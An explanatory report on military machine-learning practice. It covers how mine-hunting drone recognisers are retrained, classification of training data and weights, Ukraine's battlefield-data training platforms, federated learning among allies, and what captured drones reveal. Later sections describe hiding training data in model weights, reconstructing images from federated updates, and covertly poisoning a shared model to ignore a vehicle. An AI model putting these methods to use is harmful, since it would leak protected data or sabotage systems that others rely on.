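Analysts then label the recordings. Checking only the objects that the model marked is quickest and corrects its false alarms, but someone has to look through the rest of the recordings to find the mines it missed. A complete check takes a lot of work because a drone that moves at 1.5 metres per second and sees a strip 100 metres wide covers 5.4 square kilometres in ten hours. Haase, whose Navy team needs such recognisers, said in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* that learning from a handful of examples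 would be ideal but "is not the world we live in".

Engineers add the new pictures to the old ones and continue training from the existing weights. If they used only the new pictures, the model could lose some of its ability to recognise older mines. They then test the model on surveys kept out of training. They have to hold back whole surveys rather than random pictures, because a drone often records the same rock several times, and the test score would be too high if the model had already seen that rock in training.

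Testing is hard to speed up because small tests give imprecise results. If the new model finds 45 of 50 practice mines, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. The Navy may have only one or two recorded examples of a new type of enemy mine, so it may have to send out a model without knowing how well it detects that type.

Once the model passes testing, engineers convert it to run on the drone's small processor. Latent AI, for instance, sells software that optimises models for edge devices. According to Bloomberg, the Navy can then send the model by radio when the drone surfaces, without taking the drone out of the sea. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that the Navy could previously update recognition software only when it serviced the hardware. Training a small recognition model usually takes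 hours or days, so most of the original six months was probably spent waiting.

Training takes place in a government section of Amazon's cloud at Impact Level 5, one step below Secret, so the published six-day cycle appears to involve only data below Secret. Three contractor teams share the section, and access controls stop them from seeing one another's data. In *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025), Domino Data Lab said it would soon operate at Level 6 and was seeking a facility clearance, but its August 2026 account of AMMO still mentions only Level 5. A Secret version may exist, but it would probably run more slowly, because fewer cleared analysts could label the recordings and every transfer of data into the network or models out of it would have to be controlled.

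### Why inference has to be on board

A rough calculation shows that the sonar produces data far faster than the link can carry it. Suppose the sonar looks 50 metres to each side. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so the echo from the edge of the strip returns after 100 / 1,500 = 0.067 seconds, and the drone can send about 15 pulses a second. If it records one two-byte number for every two centimetres across the 100-metre strip, each pulse produces 5,000 numbers, or 10,000 bytes. The total is 150,000 bytes, or 1.2 million bits, per second.

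An acoustic modem, which sends data as sound, might reach 5,000 bits per second over a few kilometres in good conditions. The sonar therefore produces data 240 times as fast as the modem can send it. The table gives the same calculation for other links, using round figures for their speeds, and includes the time needed to send a five-megabyte model in the other direction.

| Link | Assumed speed (bits per second) | One hour of sonar data (540 MB) | A 5 MB model |
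|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic modem, under water | 5,000 | 10 days | 2.2 hours |
| Basic satellite link, on the surface | 2,400 | 21 days | 4.6 hours |
| Radio to a nearby ship, on the surface | 10 million | 7 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Cable, after recovery | 1 billion | 4 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

Better sonar will widen the gap. According to HigherGov, which summarises budget documents, the Navy is starting to design synthetic aperture sonar into its small underwater drones. This sonar combines the echoes of many pulses into a sharper picture. A version with 64 receivers, each recording 120,000 bytes per second, would produce about 61 million bits per second, roughly 50 times as much as the simple sonar.

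With a model on board, the drone can send its conclusions. The acoustic modem sends a 20-byte report with the position, time, type and score of a suspected mine in a thirtieth of a second. A small picture of the object, 100 by 100 pixels at one byte each, takes 16 seconds.

A mine-hunting drone does not need to carry a model if the navy can wait for results. The drone can record everything and leave the analysis to a computer on the ship after recovery, so a captured drone would hold recordings but no model. This takes longer, and the drone cannot turn round to inspect a suspicious object from another angle. The model must be on board when commanders want results before the drone returns or want the drone to act on them.

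### Training on data that is not secret

The most reliable way to keep a secret off a drone is to leave it out of the model's training data. Engineers can train the model on commercial seabed surveys, recordings of dummy mines from exercises, and data on mines whose shapes are public, such as the Italian Manta. Many navies have bought the Manta, a cone about a metre wide and a little under half a metre high.

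Real pictures of mines are scarce, so engineers often make synthetic ones, meaning artificial examples that a program generates. They can paste a recorded mine onto many different seabeds or calculate its appearance from its shape. Part of the physics is simple. If the sonar is at height H above a flat seabed and an object of height h lies at horizontal distance r, the shadow behind the object has length

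L = r × h / (H − h)

A Manta mine 0.45 metres high, 40 metres from a sonar that is 10 metres above the seabed, casts a shadow of 40 × 0.45 / 9.55, or about 1.9 metres. A program can calculate this for thousands of distances and angles without anyone laying a mine.

A model trained on simulated sonar data loses accuracy on real seabeds. Simple simulations leave out barnacles, half-buried mines, echoes off the sea surface and schools of fish. The model can also learn quirks of the simulator, such as shadows with unnaturally clean edges. Engineers therefore need some real recordings for training and more for testing.

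Synthetic data can also be classified. If a spy provides the dimensions of an unknown mine and a program draws 10,000 pictures of it, the pictures derive from the spy's report and take its classification. The same problem arises when engineers use Secret pictures to train the program that generates the synthetic ones. Synthetic data helps least with the enemy's newest weapon and most with objects that are already public but rarely recorded.

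### A small model for one task

Distillation passes the skill of a large model, the teacher, to a small one, the student. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google popularised it in 2015. The teacher stays ashore and produces answers for many pictures, and engineers train the student to match those answers. The pictures need no human labels, so they can come from ordinary unclassified surveys.

The method works because the teacher's answers include its doubts. A recogniser first gives each type of object a score z and then converts the scores into probabilities:

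pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, called the temperature, is normally 1. If an object scores 4 for mine, 2 for rock and 0 for fish trap, the probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at T = 1, and roughly 50, 31 and 19 per cent at T = 4. The second set shows the student much more clearly that this mine looks something like a rock and less like a fish trap, whereas a human label would give only "mine".

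Engineers can also narrow the student's task. If the teacher distinguishes 40 types of mine, they can train the student to answer only "mine" or "not a mine". An enemy who captured the student would not find a list of the types the Navy knows, although it could still test the model on its own mines and see which it detects. But sailors need to know the type of mine to choose a way to disarm it, so they would have to identify it from the pictures themselves.

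Distillation doesn't settle the classification question. If the teacher learned from Secret recordings, the student's training answers come from Secret weights. An official who thinks weights inherit the classification of their training data would mark the student Secret too. The argument for a lower marking is that the student never processed a Secret picture and has little room to store one, but tests would have to support this. The student also usually does worse than the teacher on rare objects, and engineers have to repeat the distillation after every update to the teacher.

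### Dividing the computation

Another option is to split the model between the drone and the base. A neural network works in layers, each of which processes the output of the one before it. The drone can run the early layers and send their output to the base, which runs the rest. An enemy who captures the drone then has only part of the model.

The underwater link is too slow for the simple version, because the drone's part would have to compress the sonar stream 240-fold, and even then the modem could send nothing else. Compressing the data that much would also discard faint details that might distinguish a mine from a rock.

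Dividing the work by object is more practical. The drone runs a simple unclassified detector, set to report anything vaguely like a mine, and sends small pictures of the objects it finds to the ship. A better model there, perhaps a Secret one, then identifies which are mines. At 40 objects an hour and 16 seconds per picture, sending them would take up the modem for about 11 minutes of every hour. The delay is not a problem, because a signal takes two seconds to cover three kilometres under water and a slow drone moves only six metres during the four-second round trip.

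The weakness of this arrangement is that the better model never receives a picture of any mine the detector overlooks. Long transmissions can also reveal a drone to an enemy's underwater microphones, which is a minor risk in an escorted shipping lane but a serious one near a hostile port. Aerial drones have faster links, but they are also affected by the jamming and delay that limit cloud-hosted weapons.

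### One mission at a time

A navy can load a drone with only the model it needs for its current search. Before a search in the Strait of Hormuz, technicians could load a model trained for that seabed and for the mines Iran is thought to own, and leave the models for the Baltic and the South China Sea ashore. A captured drone would then reveal only the Hormuz model. Quick updates make this practical, because a navy that needs six months to change a model will want a single model for everything.

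Loading a different model for each mission depends on good intelligence. If Iran has bought a mine that the Navy does not expect in the Gulf, the narrow model may miss it. Technicians can reduce this risk by adding a general "unknown object" category, but that produces more false alarms. They must also record which version is on each drone, or they could send one to the Gulf with a model for the Baltic.

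An enemy who finds a model tuned to a particular mine learns that the Navy expects to meet that mine. Losing this model still does less damage than losing a general one, and the loss matters less once the mission is over. Erasing the model before capture is a separate protection that depends on the drone's hardware.

### Secret parameters in a separate file

Combat aircraft have long carried sensitive data in files separate from their main software. F-35 fighters of the same version share the main software that controls their sensors and displays. A mission data file describes the radars, aircraft and missiles that the pilot may meet in a particular region. When the F-35 detects a radar signal, its computer compares features such as frequency and the time between pulses with the entries in the file. A match gives the pilot the probable type of radar, and the aircraft can plan a route around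 its range.

American specialists at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida write these files for different regions. Some allies have their own laboratories, including one shared by Australia and Britain, and can keep their own information about threats while flying the same aircraft. When an enemy radar changes its signal, the specialists can update the file without rewriting the aircraft's software.

This convenience depends on the laboratory keeping its files current. The Pentagon's testing office criticised the American laboratory for years over inadequate equipment, which slowed the production of files. An aircraft with an out-of-date file may misidentify a new radar or fail to identify it. The separation also doesn't protect a file once it is loaded onto the aircraft, so anyone who recovers a readable file from a wreck learns which radars the Americans can identify.

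Copying this arrangement with a neural network takes extra work because engineers cannot simply cut what it has learned about one mine out of its weights. They have to plan the division before training, for example by confining everything learned from secret data to a LoRA add-on for a public base model.

Another design is closer to the F-35's. Engineers train a network on public data to turn each sonar picture into a list of numbers, so that similar objects get similar lists. A separate table holds the lists for known mines, and the drone looks for the nearest match. With 30 types of mine, 10 examples of each, and 256 four-byte numbers per example, the table takes up about 307,000 bytes. Even the acoustic modem could send it in a little over eight minutes. Analysts can add a new type of mine by adding rows to the table, without retraining the network.

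This design is usually less accurate than training the whole network on the secret pictures, because a network trained only on public pictures of mines may ignore the feature that identifies a new one. The table also reveals some information, since an enemy can compare its own mines with the entries. But technicians can store and repair the drones as unclassified equipment and load the table shortly before launch, so they would need to protect a much smaller file for a much shorter time.

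### The Army's unclassified network

In the early 2020s the US Army began to move the field networks of its brigades and smaller units from Secret to SBU-E, an unclassified but encrypted category. Higher headquarters still use Secret networks. Previously, soldiers needed clearances and specially controlled equipment even to share a map of their own positions. Unclassified networks are cheaper, and allied units can join them more easily.

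The change makes sense because much battlefield information soon loses its value. The position of a moving platoon may be very useful to an enemy for an hour and almost useless the next day. Commercial encryption can keep it secret for much longer than an hour. If a soldier loses a radio, the unit can cut it off from the network.

The same reasoning covers much of what a drone produces, such as the position of a lorry it has just seen, which goes out of date on its own. It works less well for a model's weights, because an army may load the same recogniser on thousands of drones and use it for months. An enemy who obtains one copy can look for ways to fool all of them, and the copy stays useful until the army replaces the model. Frequent replacement, as in AMMO, shortens this period.

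The change also puts pressure on engineers to keep models unclassified. Secret files may cross an unclassified network if equipment approved for the purpose encrypts them, but the machine that decrypts them must also be approved for Secret. An army that wants to send new models over its SBU-E network to ordinary tablets and small drones therefore needs models that are not Secret. Its units can send their pictures back over the same network for retraining on a Level 5 system. Secret data would still be useful, mainly at headquarters, for testing models or deciding which ones to send.

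The Army has accepted some risk here, because a network that collects thousands of unclassified positions contains a picture of the whole force, which is another case of the compilation problem. An army can limit how much each device stores, but someone has to decide how much unclassified information to allow on a tablet that could be captured.

### The right to retrain

None of these arrangements works if the government lacks the legal right to change the model. The Pentagon usually negotiates for the rights it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train its users. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that these rights do not usually cover upgrades. A navy could therefore be allowed to use a mine-recognition model but not to retrain it to recognise a new type of mine.

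Trope traces the Pentagon's concern to older weapons. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Army and Air Force had fewer choices in maintaining systems such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft because they lacked rights to technical data. Without those rights, the original manufacturers could become the only possible suppliers of later work. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes to help its contract officers avoid the same problem.

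Under the usual defence contract rules, the government's rights in software depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it generally receives unlimited rights. If it shared the cost with the contractor, it normally receives government purpose rights for five years, which let it hire another company to modify the software, and unlimited rights afterwards. Its rights are much narrower for software developed entirely at private expense, and for commercial products it usually accepts the seller's standard licence. The Pentagon can negotiate other terms. Trained weights fit awkwardly into these categories, which are older than modern machine learning, so a contract should name the weights.

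To retrain a contractor's recogniser itself, the Navy would need:

- the full weights in a form that engineers can train, because the compressed copy on the drone is a poor starting point;
- the model's design and the code for preparing data, training and converting the result for the drone;
- the training data with its labels, or at least the right to keep and reuse the recordings that its own drones made;
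- the tests that the original model passed, so that engineers can check whether an update has made anything worse;
- a licence to modify the model, use the result on all its vehicles and let other contractors do the same.

The Navy has not published the licence terms for the AMMO recognisers, so it is unclear what rights it has over them. Domino says its platform can export models to outside formats, which would help the Navy switch tools, but being able to export a model does not give the Navy permission to modify it.

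Without those rights, the Navy would have to give the original contractor the new recordings each time it wanted an update. If the recordings are unclassified, this takes time and money. If they are Secret, the contractor also needs cleared staff and an approved facility, and more people outside the Navy learn what its sonar recorded. If the contractor has neither, the drones keep the old model.

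## Ukraine's shared battlefield data for training

Ukraine's armed forces film Russian tanks, guns and drones every day, while private companies build most of the drones that need to recognise them. The government does not want to give those companies the recordings. Since January 2026 it has instead let them train and test their models on the recordings inside a secure platform, from which they can take only the trained models.

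### Two platforms

The first platform, Brave1 Dataroom, is named after the government's programme for defence start-ups. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* lists the other partners as the digital ministry, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, whose software the platform runs on. It began with pictures of Shahed-type attack drones, for training interceptor drones. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia was making more than 400 such drones a day and planned to make 1,000. At launch, only Ukrainian companies could use the Dataroom, mainly because the data were sensitive.

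Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies through a second platform, Avengers Labs. The ministry's technology centre built it and also runs DELTA, the system in which Ukrainian units share maps, drone video and plans. On 12 March the government approved what the prime minister called an experimental project to let partners train AI on battlefield data, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Denmark followed on 18 November, when the Danish and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a letter of intent (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*, 2026). UA.News' *Ukraine and Denmark will jointly develop military technologies based on AI* reports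 that the ministry signed a separate access agreement with a Danish defence AI centre.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | Brave1 and partners, on Palantir software | The ministry's technology centre |
| Data | Visual and thermal pictures of aerial targets | More than 5 million labelled frames of ground and aerial targets |
| Open to | Ukrainian companies | Ukrainian companies and foreign partners |
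| Ukrainian companies using it, according to the ministry | More than 100 | More than 30 |

The Dataroom figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, and the Avengers Labs figure comes from LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The same company may be counted in both.

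### What the data contain

Most of the Avengers frames come from drones whose video passes through DELTA. The frames, which include daylight and thermal images, show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aircraft such as Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026) reports more than six million object detections, or a little over one per frame. The ministry has not explained who labels the frames or how it checks the labels.

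Five million video frames contain less variety than five million separate photographs would, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* says the material comes from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would have supplied 100 frames on average, many of them showing the same vehicle a moment later. Even so, a private company could hardly film that many flights over an enemy army, and the ministry keeps adding new material.

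LB.ua reports that the ministry anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, to avoid extra risk to soldiers. The ministry has not explained what it removes, but the coordinates and unit names that often appear on drone video are obvious candidates.

### Training without seeing the pictures

The ministry has not published the platform's workflow, but its rules are consistent with a common arrangement in which a developer submits a model and its training code. The platform runs the code on the labelled frames, tests the result on held-back frames, and returns the scores and the new weights. The developer can then change the settings and try again.

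British companies will not be able to download the frames or, LB.ua reports, access them directly. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters of the March decision, Resolution No. 310, confirms that the rules forbid any direct access that would allow someone to extract, copy or pass on the content. This protects the recordings but makes the developers' work harder. When a model confuses a lorry with a rocket launcher, engineers usually look at the pictures it got wrong, and often find a bad label. Developers who receive only scores can't check the pictures and have to guess why the model failed.

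Developers also have to trust the platform, because they put their own models into a system that another government runs. A British company would hesitate to bring a recogniser already trained on Secret British images.

### Who gets in

Companies apply by letter to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, which has 30 days to review each application. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists the main conditions. Owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the company must not own a business there, be under sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. Accepted companies sign an agreement that covers the territory and period of use, confidentiality, liability, how the ministry will monitor compliance, and whether subcontractors may take part. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the rights.

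Foreign companies face an extra stage. The British defence ministry was to choose up to 12 of them by competition, from proposals that met both countries' requirements, and the winners would then have to pass Ukrainian export-control procedures. The first competition asked for models that help drones work when their links to operators or satellite navigation are poor. Two other joint projects had started with the British companies Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, according to Janes. One uses Ukrainian data to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors, and the other develops low-power AI chips for unmanned systems.

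None of these conditions resembles an American security clearance. They concern who owns a company, whereas a clearance concerns what one person may see.

### Sensitive or secret

The ministry calls the databases "sensitive", but neither its launch announcements for the two platforms nor Asters' summary of the resolution describes the training frames as state secrets. Ukrainian law requires a personal clearance for access to any of its three grades of state secret, so a platform that admits private companies after checks on ownership and sanctions probably holds no state secrets. The delay and the removal of identifying details would help keep the frames below the lowest grade. Some of the original recordings in DELTA may still be secret.

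The resolution is stricter about what the project produces. It counts AI models developed in the project as military-purpose goods, along with programs and databases, and the ministry needs a permit from the State Export Control Service to export them. Ukraine therefore treats a trained model more like a weapon part than a document. This avoids the American argument over whether weights inherit the classification of their training data, since an export permit can cover a model regardless of the data used to train it. It is unclear whether a British company needs a separate permit for each model it trains.

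The terms of the Dataroom are less public. IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Accused of Harvesting Combat Data*, which draws on an Al Jazeera report of 5 November, describes complaints that Ukraine has not disclosed its agreement with Palantir. Denys Shtilerman, a co-owner of the missile and drone maker Fire Point, argued that combat data were a strategic state asset, not free raw material. Palantir replied that customers own and control their data and that it never keeps the data or uses them for its own purposes. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London thinks a company can benefit from processing data without doing either. She has a point, because engineers who help hundreds of teams build interceptors learn which methods work, and they remember this even if they are banned from copying files.

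### Reported results

The ministry says a detection system trained on the Avengers data finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, by day and night, and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The system runs in DELTA, so these figures describe the ministry's own model, not the models that companies have trained on the platform.

The ministry does not say how it counted the targets the system missed, or how often the system reports a target that is not there. At this scale, even one false alarm per stream would mean operators had to dismiss more than 3,000 a day. No independent test is public.

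There is less evidence about the companies' products. LB.ua reports that three products developed with Avengers Labs are in use on the battlefield. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies* cites a ministry statement that dozens of AI systems are at the front, but does not link them to either platform.

### The model leaves

The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the final stage. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area and finds targets by itself. Both work best with the model on board, especially where Russia jams the radio link, so the weights end up on drones that Russian forces often capture. Under the Pentagon's reported plan for training on classified data, by contrast, the trained models would probably never leave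 the data centre.

Russia would find it difficult to recover the recordings from a small captured model. A five-megabyte recogniser trained on five million frames has only one byte of weights per frame, so it might retain something of a few unusual frames at most. Russia already knows what its own tanks look like, so it would gain more from testing its camouflage against the model than from recovering the recordings.

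Shared data could make those tests more valuable, because models trained on the same pictures tend to make some of the same mistakes. Camouflage that defeats one company's drone may also defeat its competitors' drones. If British and Danish companies train on the same pictures, their countries' armed forces could end up with the same weakness.

A dishonest developer could extract more training data from a model than an enemy who captured a drone running it. In 2017 Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that training code can hide its training data in the weights while the model still performs well. They assumed that the author of the code never saw the data and received only the finished model, which is very close to the arrangement in Ukraine. One of their methods stores the data in the least significant digits of each weight, which barely affect the model's answers.

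The amount of data a developer could hide in a model's weights depends on the model's size. A five-megabyte model with four-byte weights has 1.25 million weights. Using two bytes of each would give 2.5 megabytes, enough for 50 compressed pictures of 50 kilobytes each. A 500-megabyte model could carry 5,000. The platform could guard against this by reading the developers' code, limiting the size of models and rounding the weights before release. Rounding would destroy anything hidden in the last digits, but data hidden by other methods would survive.

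The documented checks on outgoing models are legal ones, namely the access agreement, export control and the ministry's monitoring of compliance. Asters' summary mentions no technical test of the weights for stored frames or hidden data. The ministry may run such tests without announcing them, but the public case for the arrangement currently depends on the ministry's choice of companies and on the delay and anonymisation that make a leaked frame less harmful.

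Ukraine may eventually share finished models with allies instead of giving them access to data. Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1 спільно з Palantir запускають платформу Dataroom* reports a plan, from the Dataroom press release, to pass on algorithms that have been tested in battle. The allies would not need the recordings, but more countries would hold copies of the same weights.

### Federated learning

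Avengers Labs requires one country to collect the data and the others to trust its platform. Allies who each hold secret pictures may refuse to put them in one place. Federated learning lets them train a common model by exchanging model updates while each country keeps its own pictures.

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in 2016. A coordinator sends every participant the same starting weights. Each participant trains them on its own data for a while and returns the result, and the coordinator averages the returned weights:

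w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from participant k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples. If three allies have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 photographs, their weights count for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the average. The coordinator sends out the average, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. For a five-megabyte recogniser, 200 rounds would take only about two gigabytes of traffic per ally.

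The allies first have to agree on a model design and a list of labels. If one marks every armoured vehicle as a tank and another separates tanks from troop carriers, the averaged model will not reliably tell them apart. Differences in the data also slow training. If one ally has photographed launchers only in snow and another only in desert, their updates move the weights in different directions.

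### What the updates reveal

An update can disclose the data behind it. Consider one unit in a network's first layer that multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds a constant b, so that its output is z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Training measures how the error E changes with each of these numbers:

∂E/∂wᵢ = (∂E/∂z) × xᵢ and ∂E/∂b = ∂E/∂z

Dividing the first by the second gives xᵢ, the pixel. If a participant sent these values for a single photograph, the coordinator could recover the photograph exactly, provided that ∂E/∂b was not zero.

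Most image recognisers begin with a different kind of layer, and updates normally combine many pictures. In these cases, attackers start from random pixels and adjust them until they would produce the same update. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered small images and short texts this way in 2019. A year later, Jonas Geiping and colleagues did the same with larger photographs and deeper networks, and found that averaging over several images did not reliably prevent it. Recovery becomes much harder when a participant trains on thousands of pictures before sending an update, as an ally could.

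Participants can also hide their updates from the coordinator. In secure aggregation, each pair of allies agrees on a list of random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The lists cancel in the total, so the coordinator learns only the sum. This protects updates much less well in a small alliance than across a million phones. With two members, either can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With three, each learns the combined update of the other two. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to detect an ally, or an intruder in an ally's network, sending changes that train the model to ignore a certain vehicle.

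Differential privacy can limit how much information leaks from any one photograph, though it usually reduces accuracy. Hiding an entire country's contribution would take far more noise, because an alliance of three countries has only three contributions to average.

Military use of federated learning appears to be mostly experimental. In the late 2010s, a research alliance funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry studied its use in coalitions, including cases where partners accept only part of one another's models. The closest public field trial took place in April 2023, when Australia, Britain and the United States flew a mixed swarm of drones at Upavon in southern England to find and track military vehicles. The British government said that the three countries had exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight, and called both world firsts. It published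 no accuracy figures, and its account describes swapping models, not federated averaging. Swapping finished models avoids hundreds of rounds of updates, but it gives each partner the others' weights to examine indefinitely.

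## Captured drones and what can be recovered from them

When a drone comes down intact on the enemy's side of the front, the enemy gets the chance to study its model's weights, as allies do when they agree to swap models. The enemy can recover several things from the drone, and some take far more work than others.

| What the captor recovers | What it needs | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Tools and a parts catalogue | Suppliers, rough date of manufacture, likely abilities |
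| Stored imagery | Readable storage | Where the owner flies and how good its pictures are |
| Software | Readable storage | Which objects the drone looks for, and how it steers |
| Weights | Readable storage, or laboratory methods if the maker protected them | How the recogniser responds to any picture |
| Ways to deceive the recogniser | A working copy, or many observed attacks | Which camouflage and decoys work |

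### The American drone in Iran

In early December 2011 Iran took possession of an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone. Officials quoted in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011) said it had been flying a mission for the CIA. The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* (2011) reported that American planners considered going in to destroy it, but they left it there. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

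Iran's claims grew over the next 14 months. In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that his engineers had cracked the drone's codes. As proof he described its earlier flights, including some over Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. The Iran Primer's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* quotes him as saying Iran could not have learned this without the aircraft's software and hard disks. This is weak proof, because American newspapers had reported in May 2011 that stealth drones had watched the compound. Iran also announced that it was building a copy, according to 6abc's *Iran says it's building copy of captured US drone* (2012).

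That December Hajizadeh said his technicians had decoded everything and knew each mission the drone had flown. Iran's state news agency, IRNA, reported the claim in *Iran completes decoding US RQ-170 Sentinel data* and also credited a cyber attack with bringing the drone down. The United States has never confirmed how it came down. In February 2013 Iranian state television broadcast video that it said came from the aircraft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran airs footage allegedly from captured US drone*.

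American defence officials doubted that Iran could extract much useful data from the drone, because it carried technology to minimise the intelligence on board, according to PRI's *Iran says it 'cracked' codes of downed American stealth drone* (2012). Both governments had reasons to misrepresent how much Iran could recover, since Iran wanted to look capable and the Pentagon wanted to play down the damage.

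A drone shot down in 2018 confirmed part of the copying claim. That February, an Israeli helicopter downed an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria. Israeli officers said its makers had drawn on Western technology, and analysts recognised the RQ-170's shape. Iran could therefore build and fly a drone that looked like the Sentinel, but it could have done so from measurements alone. The wreck did not show whether Iran had decoded the stored data, and Washington has not publicly confirmed that it did. Iran's claims concern flight records and video, not a trained model.

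### Reading a parts list

Ukraine publishes far more about the drones it captures. The best-documented type is the V2U, a small Russian attack drone that first appeared in combat in February 2025. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, released details of its parts that June. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a camera, a laser rangefinder, a 128-gigabyte drive and a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and machine vision. American export controls on data-centre AI processors do not cover the Jetson, and the cheapest version costs $249. NVIDIA says that it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track resales, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*

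Accounts differ slightly even on the list of parts. In a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), HUR identifies the board that holds the Jetson as a Leetop A203. Other accounts call it an A603.

What the parts do is less certain. HUR suggested that the drone navigates by comparing camera pictures with images stored on its drive. It also took the single satellite-navigation module as a sign that the designers expected jamming. Both are reasonable inferences from the hardware, but neither is based on observing the software run.

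Early V2Us carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a pilot could steer them. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects captured drones, reported a third V2U without a modem. He concluded that the drone now navigated and attacked entirely by itself, according to Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026). Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the missing modems. But a drone without a radio could also fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates, an objection that Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* raises about another Russian type. The missing modem shows that nobody was steering the drone, but not that it picked its own target.

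The drones' behavior was just as hard to interpret. In May 2025 seven V2Us attacked vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Long War Journal notes that the software may have confused civilian vehicles with military ones, or that its makers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as targets. Someone who reads the software might be able to tell which explanation is right, though an observer on the ground cannot.

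Recovered parts can also cast doubt on a manufacturer's claims. Russia's Kronshtadt promoted its Orion drone as a platform for AI, but Ukrainian specialists who took wrecks apart found none of the advanced computing that such functions normally need. Bondar concludes that Orion is an ordinary piloted drone with some automated help. The presence of a suitable computer is weaker evidence, because its use may be unclear. In February 2026, Beskrestnov found an unfamiliar computer on a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced Russian drone. He identified it as a module for recognising targets but said he did not yet know what it did there, according to Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026).

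### Drones without encryption

Examiners have also read some of the software. In August 2025 Beskrestnov said the V2U's program contained names for attack, reconnaissance and delivery versions of the drone. The reconnaissance version had appeared along the whole front that week, and only the delivery version had not yet been seen, according to Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025). From the names, Ukraine could infer that Russia planned to build one.

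Bondar reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, an object-recognition model whose design anyone can download. She also writes that it works by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying objects, but a standard YOLOv5 model gives every object it finds a class, such as "car" or "person". The developers may have changed the design, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong.

The most detailed examination followed an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a nearby building and killed three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises the New York Times investigation. The Jetson modules from this drone and from earlier ones that had not exploded were unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could open the terrain pictures and the code that specified which types of object to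 attack, apparently including propane tanks. Such code is much better evidence of on-board target selection than a missing antenna. NVIDIA confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side.

Vadym Kushnikov, an expert quoted by Rzeczpospolita, said the system's makers had trained it in virtual reality. If so, they used synthetic images, and the weights may contain nothing from Russian reconnaissance.

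A drone that steers by comparing the ground with stored images must carry those images, so they can be recovered without extracting them from a model's weights. At half a metre per pixel and three bytes per pixel, an image of one square kilometre takes up 12 megabytes. The V2U's drive could hold uncompressed images of all the ground within 50 kilometres of a launch point, which is about 7,850 square kilometres, or 94 gigabytes. If the images came from a secret satellite, their sharpness would reveal their source, even if engineers had kept secret photographs out of the recogniser's training data.

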